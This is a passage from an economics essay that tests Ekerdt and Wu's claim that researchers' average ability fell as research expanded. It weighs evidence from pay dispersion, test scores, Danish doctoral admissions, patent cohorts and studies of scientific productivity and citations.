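The large estimate therefore depends on assuming that graduates with more general ability are no more likely than others to choose research. Ekerdt and Wu defend treating general and specific ability as independent by citing studies of positive selection into college. Those studies support the claim that graduates became less able on average as college expanded, but do not show which graduates choose research. In 1960 researchers earned about 54% more than other graduates. With Ekerdt and Wu's parameters, nearly all of this gap comes from research-specific ability. If some of it arose because graduates with the most general ability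 preferred research, the true fall would probably lie between the single-ranking figures and Ekerdt and Wu's estimate.

### From falling ability to faster growth

To see how much the fall in ability changes φ and the growth forecast, take λ as 1 and rearrange the balance condition for steady growth:

φ = 1 − (growth of researcher numbers + growth of average ability) / growth of technology

In their November 2024 calculation, Ekerdt and Wu use growth rates of 2.6% a year for the number of researchers and 1.5% for TFP. With constant ability, φ is −0.72. A 48.9% fall in average ability over 57 years is a compound decline of 1.18% a year, so effective research labour grew by only about 1.4% a year, which raises φ to 0.07. With population growth of 1% a year, the higher φ raises long-run income growth from 0.58% to 1.08% a year, a factor of 1.85. The draft also gives the decline in ability as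 0.86% a year, but that is a simple average (48.9 divided by 57) and would give a φ of about −0.15.

The size of the correction depends only on the growth of researcher numbers and of ability:

corrected long-run growth / uncorrected long-run growth = growth of researcher numbers / growth of effective research labour

TFP growth cancels out. So does λ, which Ekerdt and Wu include in the final version of their model.

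This ratio makes the published figure of 1.85 easy to check. Growth of 2.6% a year for 57 years multiplies the number of researchers by 4.4. But elsewhere in the same draft, Ekerdt and Wu say the number rose more than sixfold. Six times as many researchers with half the average ability supply three times as much effective labour. The natural logarithms of 6 and 3 are 1.79 and 1.10, so the correction is 1.79/1.10, or about 1.6. The table applies the same calculation to each estimate of the fall in ability.

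| Fall in average ability | Correction if researchers increased 4.4-fold | Correction if researchers increased sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 24% (single ranking, σ = 1) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 48.9% (November 2024 draft) | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 52.6% (final version) | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 60% (May 2024 draft) | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The May 2024 draft also reported a correction of 2.6, which matches the slower growth in researcher numbers.

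The choice between these growth rates can also change the sign of φ. In slides from January 2025, Ekerdt and Wu described their correction as a move from "fishing out" to "standing on the shoulders of giants", meaning from a negative φ to a positive one. If researchers increased sixfold and TFP grew by 1.5% a year, halving their average ability would raise φ only from −1.1 to −0.3, so existing knowledge would still make new ideas harder to find. Falling ability would then account for about two-fifths of the decline in research productivity per head, measured in logarithms.

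### When the fall would end

In Ekerdt and Wu's model, researchers' average ability stops falling once the share of workers in research and the share with degrees both level off. A constant research share is not enough, because most of the fall comes from the growth in college attendance. If the research share stayed at its 2017 level while the share of workers with degrees rose from 37% to 50%, average ability would fall by another 18% under the November 2024 parameters. Research would recruit the same fraction of the workforce, but from a less select group of graduates. If college attendance shrank instead, average ability would rise again.

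The correction also slows growth's approach to its long-run rate. Ekerdt and Wu note that, with a constant research share, the time needed to close half of the gap is proportional to 1/(1 − φ), so moving φ from −0.72 to 0.07 makes that time 1.85 times as long. The higher long-run forecast is therefore a weaker guide to growth over the next few decades than it might seem.

### The dispute over the wage deflator

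The correction for ability also applies to the estimates by Bloom and his co-authors, who divide research spending by an average wage. Ekerdt and Wu argue that this removes the change in ability that the measure should keep.

The deflator removes changes in average ability over time but preserves differences in ability within a single year. A company that pays its researchers twice the average wage counts as having two researchers for each one it employs, which is right if they are twice as able.

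Bloom and his co-authors deflate research spending by the earnings of graduates in general, which would matter if researchers' ability had changed differently from that of other graduates. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, the average ability of both groups falls at almost the same rate, because both declines result from the expansion of college. If research had instead recruited from the top of a single ranking, average ability would have fallen more among graduates than among researchers, and the deflated measure would tend to grow faster than the number of researchers. Ekerdt and Wu show that it has grown at a similar pace to their own count of researchers, as their argument implies. The comparison is not conclusive, because the spending figures also include equipment.

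The objection to the deflator is arithmetical and holds whether ability fell by 50% or by 5%. The size of the fall determines how much the objection changes the results.

### Other causes of rising pay inequality

Ekerdt and Wu assume that selection caused the entire rise in the spread of graduates' earnings. The spread could also have grown because employers began to pay more for the same difference in ability. The variance of researchers' log earnings was 0.204 in 1960. If every gap in log pay had widened by 20%, with no change in who did research, the variance would have risen by 0.09, about two-fifths of the actual increase.

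The next table shows how the fall in graduates' general ability changes when selection explains only part of the rise in dispersion. It keeps the log-normal distribution and the college shares from the November 2024 draft.

| Part of the rise caused by selection | σ_C | Change in graduates' average general ability |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.34 | −55% |
| Half | 0.94 | −45% |
| A quarter | 0.67 | −36% |
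| A tenth | 0.42 | −25% |

The estimate shrinks slowly as selection explains less of the rise in variance, because σ_C depends on the square root of that rise. Even if selection caused only a quarter of the increase, graduates' average ability would have fallen by more than a third. Other causes of inequality are therefore a less serious problem for the estimate than the assumption that general ability does not affect which graduates choose research.

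Ekerdt and Wu considered subtracting the rise in pay dispersion among people without degrees, to remove causes that affected everyone. They decided against it because pay varies much more in that group than among researchers, which suggests that most of the group's dispersion has causes specific to it. They also note that other forces may have narrowed the spread of researchers' pay, in which case selection would have widened it by more than the data show.

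In the final version, Ekerdt and Wu rule out several narrower explanations. Almost all of the increase in pay dispersion happened within occupations, so it did not come from researchers moving between low-paid and high-paid fields. Researchers aged 35 or under show a similar increase, which counts against the explanation that an ageing workforce includes more people earning from past successes. After removing average pay differences by gender, race and Hispanic origin, the estimated fall in ability is 52.5%, almost the same as the main estimate. But none of these tests rules out a general rise in the reward for ability, which would widen pay within occupations, among the young and in every demographic group.

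A separate estimate of selection into college provides better support. According to Ekerdt and Wu, the economists Pedro Carneiro and Sokbae Lee found that graduates' pay advantage would have been about 30% higher if their average ability had not declined between 1960 and 2000. Ekerdt and Wu's model gives 32%.

They also compare the ability gap between people with and without degrees, which is 1.93 standard deviations in their model for 1960 and about 2 in work by James Heckman and colleagues. This test is weaker because the gap does not depend on σ_C. When people sort perfectly into college by a trait that follows a bell curve, the gap in standard deviations depends only on the fraction who go, and it is 1.93 when 10.5% go.

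### The shape of the ability distribution

The link between dispersion and falling ability also depends on the assumption that ability is log-normally distributed. If general ability instead followed a Pareto distribution, the variance of log ability among graduates would be the same however many people went to college, so the strength of selection could not be inferred from a change in dispersion. With a Pareto index of 2, for example, raising the graduate share from 10.5% to 37% would lower graduates' average ability by 47% and leave that variance unchanged.

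Ekerdt and Wu rejected the Pareto and similar distributions because these fix the strength of selection in advance. Under them, a 1% rise in pay per unit of ability always lowers average ability by 1%. The earnings of people who change careers provide some evidence about the true distribution without assuming it is log-normal, but these data cover only 2010 to 2015, and the estimate for 1960 is an extrapolation. The data also concern the choice between research and other graduate work, whereas nearly all of the estimated fall comes from the choice to go to college. In the final version, the estimate is more than ten times as sensitive to either change in dispersion as to either comparison between people who change careers and people who stay.

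The model also matches the change in dispersion better than its level. For 1960, it gives a variance of 0.345 for researchers' log earnings, compared with 0.204 in the data. Ekerdt and Wu suggest that their data understate dispersion because the sources cap the highest earnings and miss some top earners. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the model's variance for other graduates is 0.348, below the 0.398 in the data. In the final version, the earnings sample also excludes people who work 48 hours a week or more, who may include many of the most committed researchers.

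### Pay as a measure of research ability

Even an accurate estimate of earning power could be a poor estimate of research ability. An idea may be worth far more to the rest of the world than to the researcher's employer, and universities may pay similar salaries to colleagues of very different ability. If people differ more in their ability to find new ideas than in their pay, average research ability could have fallen by more than half as researchers became a less select group.

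The estimate could also overstate the decline in research ability. Almost all of the fall in Ekerdt and Wu's model is in general ability, which raises pay equally in research, banking and law. Some of what raises pay in all three, such as skill at negotiating, may contribute little to discovery, so halving general ability need not halve the rate at which researchers find ideas.

Another problem is the assumption that every demographic group has the same distribution of ability, because a research workforce can also grow by admitting people it used to exclude. In 1960, 10.3% of white male graduates did research, compared with 2.6% of white female graduates. As a test, Ekerdt and Wu attributed all such gaps between gender and race groups to differences in average ability rather than to barriers. The estimated fall in average researcher ability was then 53.1%.

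A similar calculation for immigrants changed the result more. The estimated fall between 1970 and 2021 was 31.7%, compared with 37.6% in the basic model, because immigrants' share of researchers grew and their relative pay rose. Ekerdt and Wu treat this as an extreme case, in which the average immigrant's research ability would be at the 95th percentile of US-born workers.

None of these variations replaces pay as the measure of ability. For that, Ekerdt and Wu turned to test scores and patents.

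## Evidence from test scores, patents and doctoral programmes

Pay depends on what employers reward, and it is observed only after people have chosen a career. Aptitude tests taken in youth avoid both problems because people take them before becoming researchers or earning a researcher's salary.

### Test scores of American scientists and engineers

Ekerdt and Wu used test scores from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has followed two groups of young people for decades. The older group was aged 14 to 22 when its survey began in 1979, and the younger group was aged about 12 to 17 when its survey began in 1997. Both groups took the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a test of arithmetic, mathematics, vocabulary and reading that the US military uses to screen recruits.

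Ekerdt and Wu counted anyone who reported a science or engineering job during the first 25 years of their survey as a scientist or engineer. The scores of these scientists and engineers shifted downwards and became more spread out between the two groups, while other workers' scores did neither. The result was the same when Ekerdt and Wu counted only people who had spent more than half of their working hours in science and engineering, so people who briefly held a technical job do not explain it.

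A lower entry threshold would produce both the fall in scientists' scores and their wider spread, since it adds people at the bottom of the range. Comparing scientists with other workers helps rule out a general fall in scores and changes in the test, which the older group took on paper and the younger group on a computer. The comparison is imperfect because, among white non-Hispanic Americans, the average score rose slightly between the two surveys while the bottom tail of the distribution grew thicker. Scientists' scores may therefore have spread out partly because everybody's did, though a wider spread in the population does not by itself explain why scientists' scores fell.

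Test scores rank people but have no natural unit. For example, the gap in scores between young people from rich and poor families looks unchanged between the two surveys if the scores are treated as quantities, but the reading gap narrows if only the ranking is used. A fall in scores at every rank would still be a fall on any scale that keeps the same ranking, but a gap that widens on one scale might not widen on another. Because the scores have no natural unit, nobody can convert the shift in them into a percentage fall in research ability.

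The weakest point is the definition of a scientist, because the youth surveys record people's occupations, not whether they do research. In many technical occupations, most graduates do no research. If the growth in technical work since the 1980s came mainly from routine jobs, scores would have fallen among scientists and engineers as a group even if researchers were as able as before. A test designed for recruits is also poor at distinguishing exceptional people from very good ones. But it does measure general ability, which accounts for nearly all of the 52.6% fall in Ekerdt and Wu's earnings model.

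### Denmark's expansion of doctoral places

Denmark's expansion of doctoral education comes close to an experiment in lowering the threshold. Starting in 2002, the government required universities to admit more doctoral students, particularly in science, technology and medicine. The intake had been steady at about 1,200 a year and reached about 2,400 in 2012. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2024), in *Tapping into Talent*, linked enrolment records to scores on the intelligence test that Danish men take for military conscription, usually at 18.

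Between 2001 and 2012, the average entrant's position in the IQ distribution fell by 0.59 percentile points a year (standard error 0.13), or about 6.5 percentile points over the eleven years. Since entrants averaged around the 80th percentile, this is equivalent to three or four points on the usual IQ scale. From 1996 to 2003 the average had risen by 0.32 percentile points a year, but with a standard error of 0.49, which is compatible with no change. Akcigit and his co-authors also found that the larger cohorts produced more innovation in total but less per person, as we would expect if average quality were diluted.

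The fall is larger than doubling the intake should have caused. High scorers are much more likely to do a doctorate, at 6% to 7% in the top percentile compared with about 0.5% at the median, but the great majority of them still do something else, so entrants are only loosely sorted by IQ. If the correlation between IQ and whatever decides entry is 0.46, and 1% of men do doctorates, the average entrant is at the 82nd percentile. Doubling the share to 2% lowers the average only to the 80th percentile, a drop about a third as large as the measured decline.

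Part of the remainder may arise because the test records go back only to 1995. A man who took the test at 18 in that year was 25 in 2002 and 35 in 2012. In the early years, nearly all the entrants with a score were therefore unusually young, while later entrants included men who had started a doctorate in their thirties. If early starters tend to score higher, the average would have fallen gradually even if no doctoral places had been added.

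The standard error is probably also too small, because Akcigit and colleagues fitted their line to three-year moving averages, in which neighbouring points share most of their data. They used formal tests and found a break in the trend, but they had no comparison group of universities that did not expand. The scores also cover only men, so they leave out the women who took up the new places.

### Evidence from elsewhere

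Other countries have expanded research similarly, but little of their data measures researchers' ability. In 18 OECD countries, the number of researchers doubled between 1980 and 2010. Ekerdt and Wu report that average TFP growth in these countries stayed at about 1% a year until 2000 and then dropped, so growth per researcher fell by more than half. Any of the causes in the idea production function could explain this decline.

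American physics in the 1960s and 1970s, which Cole and Meyer studied, is still the clearest case of an expansion without a visible fall in quality. Their measure of quality, a single citation, is much coarser than the Danish IQ test, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

More recent evidence from American firms is contrary. Fort and coauthors studied more than four decades of data on firms' research spending, patents and growth. According to the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, they found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to. This counts against the view that ideas are getting harder to find, but it is weaker evidence against dilution. If pay is proportional to ability, a firm can replace one researcher with two who are half as able for the same total pay. It then gets the same number of ideas per dollar but half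 as many per researcher.

### The patents of successive cohorts

A lower test score need not mean fewer discoveries, so Ekerdt and Wu also examined what inventors produced. They used US utility patents, which protect how an invention works, from 1980 to 2019. They grouped inventors into cohorts by the decade of their first patent and kept only the patents from the first ten years of each career. For each inventor and year, they added up the citations that the inventor's patents granted that year received over the following decade.

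Ekerdt and Wu's regression includes a separate term, called a fixed effect, for each grant year and for each cohort. The grant-year terms absorb whatever affects all of a year's patents alike, such as a change in how often patents cite one another. The cohort terms measure how inventors from different decades compare when they receive patents in the same year. This design is attractive for studying ability because inventors working in the same year draw on the same stock of ideas, so if easy ideas are running out, all of them are affected. Ekerdt and Wu then repeated the regression comparing only patents in the same technology class, and again adjusting for the number of co-inventors.

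The citation results are in log points, so a coefficient of −0.567 means that a cohort's citations are e^(−0.567), or 57%, of those of the 1980s cohort, a shortfall of 43%. The table gives the range across the three versions.

| Decade of first patent | Citations relative to the 1980s cohort, log points | Citations, percentage difference | Breakthrough patents relative to the 1980s cohort, regression coefficient |
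|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | −0.13 to −0.14 | −13% | −0.04 to −0.15 |
| 2000–2009 | −0.34 to −0.36 | −29% to −30% | −0.62 to −0.87 |
| 2010–2019 | −0.54 to −0.57 | −42% to −43% | −0.71 to −1.02 |

Bryan Kelly and colleagues define a breakthrough patent as one whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The coefficients in the last column are not log points, so they do not convert into percentage differences. Controlling for technology class and team size removes about 30% of the latest cohort's deficit in breakthroughs but hardly affects its deficit in citations. With both controls, the 1990s cohort's deficit in breakthroughs is too small to distinguish from zero.

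Ekerdt and Wu warn that later cohorts may do worse because they have less experience rather than less ability. This is a serious problem because of how the regression compares cohorts. No grant year contains both the earliest and the latest cohort, since someone whose first patent came in 1989 leaves the data by about 1999 and the 2010s cohort enters only in 2010. The regression therefore compares them indirectly, through the cohorts in between. It compares 1980s inventors with the newer 1990s inventors during the 1990s, then compares adjacent cohorts in the same way in each of the next two decades.

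In each of these comparisons, the later cohort has less experience. In 1995, for example, inventors from the 1980s had at least six years' experience and those from the 1990s had at most five. If patents are spread evenly across the first ten years of a career, the average gap is five years. If ability were the same in every cohort and each year of experience raised an inventor's citations by 4%, the regression would still show a deficit of about 0.2 log points per decade and 0.6 after three decades, slightly more than the actual result.

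As a check, Ekerdt and Wu calculated the average experience of each cohort and found that it was similar for all of them, between 1.9 and 2.4 years. But this average covers all the years in which a cohort appears, so two cohorts can have the same average even though the later one is less experienced in every year they share.

### Why cohort, year and experience cannot all be separated

Adding a term for experience would not solve the problem, because the starting year plus experience always equals the calendar year. For example, an inventor who received a first patent in 1990 and has five years' experience must be working in 1995. Inventors therefore cannot differ in only one of the three.

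Suppose that in any given year, inventors who started a year later have 4% fewer citations, and that each inventor's citations grow by 1% a year. All three accounts in the table fit both patterns.

| Account | Effect of starting one year later | Effect of a year's experience | Effect of each calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later cohorts are less able | −4% | 0% | +1% |
| Experience makes inventors better | 0% | +4% | −3% |
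| Some of each | −2% | +2% | −1% |

In the second account, inventors improve by 4% a year while conditions for all of them worsen by 3%, which leaves the observed 1% growth. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish between the three accounts, because they make the same prediction for every inventor in every year.

The difficulty applies only to steady trends. A sudden change is easier to attribute, because the effects of experience and calendar year do not usually shift abruptly at the same time as admissions policy. The Danish reform has this advantage, despite the faults in its data. Test scores from youth also avoid the difficulty, because they do not depend on how long somebody has worked. Restricting the patent data to each inventor's first year would hold experience constant, but the starting year and the calendar year would then be the same, so a decline in ability could not be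 distinguished from a shortage of easy ideas.

### Selective exit

Comparing researchers by experience is also misleading, because they do not leave at random. Suppose every generation starts with 50 people of ability 10 and 50 of ability 4. After ten years, all of the weaker group have left and the others have slipped from 10 to 8. Experienced researchers now average 8, while newcomers average 7. Everyone who stayed got worse and the two generations started out identical, but the comparison makes it look as if experience improves research and the new generation is less able than the old one.

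Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023), in *Publish or Perish*, measured this effect, which they call selective attrition, in 5.6 million biomedical articles published between 1980 and 2009. They studied each article's first author, usually a junior researcher who did most of the work, and its last author, who usually runs the laboratory. When they compared different people at different career stages, citations per article rose with experience and then fell, peaking at six to ten years for first authors and eleven to fifteen for last authors.

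The early rise disappeared once the regression included a fixed effect for each author, which compares an author's later articles with the same author's earlier ones. Articles by the least experienced first authors received 19 more citations than those by the most experienced, and for last authors the difference was 14. Both gaps are large relative to the average of 29.5 citations per article.

The fixed effects also show that weaker authors stopped publishing earlier. The average fixed effect was about −8 citations among last authors with one to five years' experience and about +3 among those at the end of their careers. As a further test, Yu and his co-authors kept only last authors whose careers lasted at least 20 years, so that early exit could not affect the results. The early rise then disappeared even without fixed effects.

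Yu and colleagues, like other researchers, have difficulty separating the effects of cohort, year and experience. They first remove the average differences between years and between fields, then estimate the effect of experience on what is left. They acknowledge that this may attribute some of the effect of ageing to differences between years.

Selective exit biases the patent comparison towards finding a decline. Inventors who still receive patents six or more years after their first are a select group, while many first-time inventors will never receive another. Each comparison in the chain of cohorts is therefore between inventors who kept patenting from one decade and a much less selected group from the next.

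The biomedical articles give a rough idea of how large the bias might be. Without fixed effects, first authors with six to ten years' experience received 3.3 more citations per article than first-time authors, or 11% of the average. Three links with a bias of that size would produce a deficit of about 30%, compared with the 43% in the patent data. Their advantage over authors with one to five years' experience was only 0.5 citations, which would produce a deficit of about 5% over three links. The patent measure may be more biased because it adds up all of an inventor's patents in a year, and in biomedicine, the number of articles a researcher publishes each year keeps rising until 21 to 25 years into the career.

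Whether research improves or worsens with experience depends on the measure. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study of 12.5 million scholars who published between 1960 and 2020. As scientists aged, their papers became more novel, meaning that they connected previously separate fields, but less disruptive, meaning that later papers citing them were more likely to cite the older work they built on as well. A research workforce can therefore become less disruptive just by getting older. Steimer also reports that the younger workforces of China and India tend to produce more disruptive work than those of the United States and Japan. China has expanded its research workforce very quickly, so age can evidently outweigh any dilution of quality caused by that expansion.

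### The burden of knowledge

In a 2009 article on the "burden of knowledge", the economist Benjamin Jones argued for another reason why later cohorts might achieve less early in their careers. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. Researchers can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly, and narrower specialists have to work in larger teams. Jones found all three trends among inventors. Yu and his co-authors note a similar delay in biomedicine, where scientists' average age at their first independent grant from the US National Institutes of Health rose from 37 in 1980 to 42 in 2007. Tougher competition for grants could also have caused that rise.

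On this account, an inventor who started in 2010 may be as able as one who started in 1980 and still produce less in the first ten years, because the newer inventor is further from the frontier of knowledge. The grant-year terms do not remove this effect. Inventors working in the same year face the same stock of knowledge, but those who started earlier learned much of it as it appeared, while newcomers have to learn it all at once. Ekerdt and Wu accept that the burden of knowledge could explain part of the patent result. They control for the number of co-inventors, which accounts for larger teams, one symptom of the burden, but not for longer study or narrower expertise. This control reduces the latest cohort's deficit in citations only from 0.555 to 0.543 log points.

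Either weaker selection or a growing burden of knowledge could explain the patent deficit, but the burden of knowledge cannot explain lower scores on a test that people sat before they began to specialise. The American and Danish test results are therefore better evidence of weaker selection, even though the patents give the most precise numbers. Unlike less selective entry, a growing burden of knowledge is a reason for a lower φ, and it would keep reducing what each new cohort achieves even after the research and graduate shares had levelled off.

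## What additional researchers contribute

Adding researchers can be worthwhile even if it lowers average ability, because newcomers who are weaker than existing researchers may still contribute a lot. How much they contribute depends on how widely researchers differ in ability.

### Measuring inequality through willingness to pay

Nobody can directly count the knowledge a scientist produces, so in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) asked American professors how much salary they would give up for more research funding or less administrative work. Professors who can do more with a grant should be willing to pay more for it. In the simplest version of the argument, a researcher turns each unit of funding into α units of output, each worth p to the researcher, and so would pay up to α × p for one more unit of funding. Dividing that maximum by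 p gives the researcher's productivity, α, without measuring output.

The full model has two inputs, funding and time:

output = α · funding^γ · time^(1−γ)

The exponent γ (gamma) is the relative importance of funding, which varies between researchers and tends to be highest in chemistry and engineering. The model also allows for differences in how much people value salary and free time, since a professor might refuse a pay cut for reasons unrelated to research.

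Bertolotti and his co-authors emailed about 132,000 professors and used 4,003 responses. The survey offered $250,000 or $1 million in extra guaranteed funding over five years in return for a lower salary, and also offered changes in administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administrative work.

Within broad fields, the professor at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th. Adjusting for narrower fields and other differences between professors reduced the ratio to 29. The field-adjusted ratio for citations was 56. Among manufacturing firms, such ratios are usually between 1.5 and 5.

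If productivity were log-normal, ratios of 29 and 52 would correspond to σ values of about 1.3 and 1.5. The less productive half of professors would then produce 6% to 10% of all output, even if everyone had the same funding and time.

Bertolotti and colleagues found that the distribution of professors' productivity has a Pareto-like upper tail with an index of about 2 to 3. At those values, the marginal researcher has between half and two-thirds of the average ability. But if universities hired everyone above a sharp threshold in such a distribution, a professor at the 90th percentile would be only two or three times as productive as one at the 10th. The measured ratio is much larger, which suggests that universities sort people imperfectly, that the survey answers contain a lot of error, or both.

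The survey uses hypothetical offers to measure what professors believe about their own productivity. Overconfidence and careless answers could widen the spread. Bertolotti and his co-authors also cannot separate talent from accumulated advantages, such as a well-equipped laboratory. They regard their estimates of inequality as plausible upper bounds.

### Who gets the money

Bertolotti and colleagues then used the model to reassign guaranteed funding and administrative duties among professors. They kept the total budget of each broad field fixed and let professors adjust their working hours. The best allocation raised total output by about 160%. Reassigning funding alone raised it by 150%, and reassigning duties alone raised it by about 1%. Achieving the same increase while keeping each professor's share of funding unchanged would require total research budgets to grow by about 41%, or $60,000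 a year per professor.

A gain of 160% would more than make up for a halving of average ability. But it is an upper bound, and funders would have trouble achieving it because rank, age, publication record and other visible characteristics explain little of the gap between the funding professors have and the funding they would get under the model.

The best allocation makes budgets slightly less unequal than they are now, mostly by changing who has the large ones. It does not concentrate money on a small elite. In *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) compared the grants of 12,720 researchers in Québec with their publications. Researchers with twice as much funding published only 14% to 25% more articles, depending on the field.

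If so, a grant to an additional researcher may produce more papers than a second grant to a well-funded one, even if the additional researcher is less able. But the size of this effect is uncertain. When Mongeon and his co-authors removed outliers, researchers with twice the funding published 32% to 90% more articles. In natural sciences and engineering, researchers with twice the funding published more than twice as many highly cited articles, which would favour concentrating funding on fewer researchers.

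### Why citations can mislead in both directions

Citation counts overstate differences in ability if scientists cite famous colleagues because they are famous. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more.

Fame seems to have only a modest direct effect on citations. Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*, a review of this literature, describes a study of biomedical scientists who won a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Papers they had published in the year before the award gained about three extra citations, and older papers gained none. Nobel laureates' citations per paper fell by about 11% after the prize, then recovered. These studies cover people who were already successful, so they cannot show how much an early lucky break matters.

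Bertolotti and colleagues tested whether researchers with strong records get more resources than their productivity justifies. Professors whose grants, publications or citations were one standard deviation higher had about 5% to 10% more funding and research time than their productivity would justify under the model. This gap is too small to explain much of a 50-fold difference, although the productivity estimates may include accumulated advantages.

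Citations can also understate inequality. Scientists stop citing some discoveries because everyone knows them. For example, many papers use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, without citing its inventors. And a citation to a minor technical detail counts as much as a citation to the idea that made the paper possible.

Even a perfect measure of what scientists achieved would not show what the world would lack without them, because somebody else might have made the same discovery soon after. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) looked for such cases in large-scale citation data and found that when a breakthrough occurs, several papers usually make equivalent advances. A star scientist may therefore speed up a discovery by only a few months or years. Ordinary researchers may be even easier to replace, which became a central point in a long dispute about whether science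 needs them.

### The Ortega hypothesis

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset thought that experimental science owed much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre" (translation printed in The Spectator, 1972). The Ortega hypothesis is that leading scientists depend on a large body of ordinary research. The rival Newton hypothesis is that they build mainly on the work of other leading scientists.

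The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the idea on physics in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). They looked at whose work 84 physicists cited in their most-cited papers, taking one paper from each. Nintil reports that 60% of the citations went to physicists at nine top departments, which employed 21% of the profession. Physicists with at least one award made up 26% of the profession and received 70% of the citations. Less important papers also relied disproportionately on the work of eminent physicists.

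The Coles concluded that physics might advance just as fast with far fewer physicists. They accepted that important papers sometimes cite obscure ones, but argued that many other people could have done the obscure work. Murray Gell-Mann, one of the physicists who proposed quarks, would be much harder to replace than someone he cited once. The argument distinguishes total from marginal contributions, since science may need a lot of routine work and still lose little if one of the many people who can do it leaves.

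Michael and Barbara MacRoberts replied that reference lists omit much of what influences a paper. If one paper combines ten earlier results, later authors may cite that paper but not the ten results. Nintil is sceptical of this defence and guesses that complete reference lists would favour the elite even more.

Stephen Turner and Daryl Chubin offered a different explanation, in which scientists differ little in talent and become eminent by luck. The elite would then receive most of the citations, but removing the other scientists would remove many people who could have joined the elite.

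A much larger test supported the Coles. *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) analysed more than 860,000 papers from 2003 and the papers they cited. In all four broad fields, the most-cited 1% of papers drew more heavily on highly cited work than less-cited papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences, smaller in the physical sciences and smallest in the social sciences.

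To check whether researchers were citing papers just because they were famous, Bornmann and his co-authors repeated the analysis using only references from 2002, which were too recent to have gathered many citations. The results barely changed. This doesn't rule out that top papers cite highly cited work because both belong to popular specialties, where papers get more citations because more people work there. Bornmann and his colleagues also point out that top papers cite a notable amount of medium-impact work, and that nobody knows whether those papers could have been written without it.

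Stephen Cole later changed his mind about the 1972 suggestion that science could shrink without slowing down. He and Meyer explicitly rejected it in *Little science, big science revisited*, after their study of physics hiring found no visible fall in quality. In their data, citations varied widely among the new recruits. Of the assistant professors hired between 1963 and 1965, 45% received no citations in any of the periods studied over eleven years, and 25% received five or more in at least one period.

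These findings are compatible if departments cannot tell in advance which recruits will succeed. Most recruits may contribute little, but hiring half as many would also lose many of the successful ones. In the earlier log-normal example with σ = 1, halving the research share from 2% to 1% still cuts effective research labour by 37% with perfect sorting, and by 44% when the correlation between selection and ability is 0.5.

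The Coles also worried that a smaller profession might put off the most talented applicants, who have other options. Scientific American's *U.S. science is in chaos* reports that nearly 95,000 scientists have left US federal employment, fewer people are entering graduate programmes, and the two main science funders are awarding about three-quarters of their usual number of grants. These changes may test that worry, but they will be a poor test of the Coles' proposal because the least able researchers are not necessarily the ones leaving.

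### Soviet mathematicians in America

Sudden changes in the number of researchers can provide evidence that citation patterns cannot. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) examines one such change. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades and specialised in different subjects from the Americans. In the late 1980s, they published 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but 0.06 for every American paper in statistics. After 1992, more than a thousand of them emigrated, 336 to the United States.

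Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet specialties to those whose research did not, before and after the Soviet collapse. After Soviet mathematicians arrived, the output of the Americans with the most overlap fell relative to the others'. They became less likely to write exceptionally successful papers, and the weaker ones became more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. These results suggest that the newcomers' ideas did not mainly help their American colleagues, because those with the most overlap should have benefited most.

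Between 1992 and 2008, the émigrés published on average 20 more papers than American mathematicians and received 143 more citations. Their work roughly made up for the decline in the Americans' output, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés greatly increased the total.

This result is stronger evidence of crowding than of low returns to ability. University jobs and journal pages were limited, so newcomers could succeed partly by displacing other people. In 1991 unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12%, and immigrants from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13% of newly hired faculty. The result might have been different if the number of jobs had grown along with the number of researchers.

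The study does show that a researcher's own papers can be a misleading measure of what they add. If an émigré published 30 papers but caused American colleagues to publish 30 fewer, the total number of papers would be unchanged, though the mathematics might still have been better. The Americans who stopped publishing may have been productive enough to keep working if there had been more jobs.

### When star scientists die

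In *Superstar Extinction*, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010) studied losses at the other end of the ability distribution, the premature and unexpected deaths of 112 eminent life scientists. They compared the output of these scientists' co-authors with that of similar researchers whose star collaborators were still alive. The co-authors' publication rate, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

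Because the deaths were unexpected, declining research probably didn't cause them, so the comparison is good evidence that stars make their collaborators more productive. But it measures the effect of losing an exceptional collaborator, so it is weak evidence of how much science would lose without an average researcher, let alone a marginal one. It also leaves out researchers who had never worked with the star. In a later study, Azoulay and other colleagues found that these researchers published more in the star's field after the star died, and that their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

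Evidence from Nazi Germany's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists is also mixed. Borjas and Doran summarise two studies by Fabian Waldinger, who found that doctoral students suffered when they lost eminent supervisors, but that the colleagues left behind did not become less productive. Losing a mentor or close collaborator may therefore matter more than losing an able colleague nearby.

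*Superstar Economists* (Hsieh, König and colleagues, 2018) estimates such effects for a whole profession, using a model in which economists work harder on a joint paper when their co-authors put in more effort. Removing one person therefore also reduces what the co-authors produce. The economists whose removal would reduce total output the most were not always the most cited, so a marginal researcher who is valuable to a strong team could contribute more than their individual record suggests.

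### A growth model where marginal innovators barely matter

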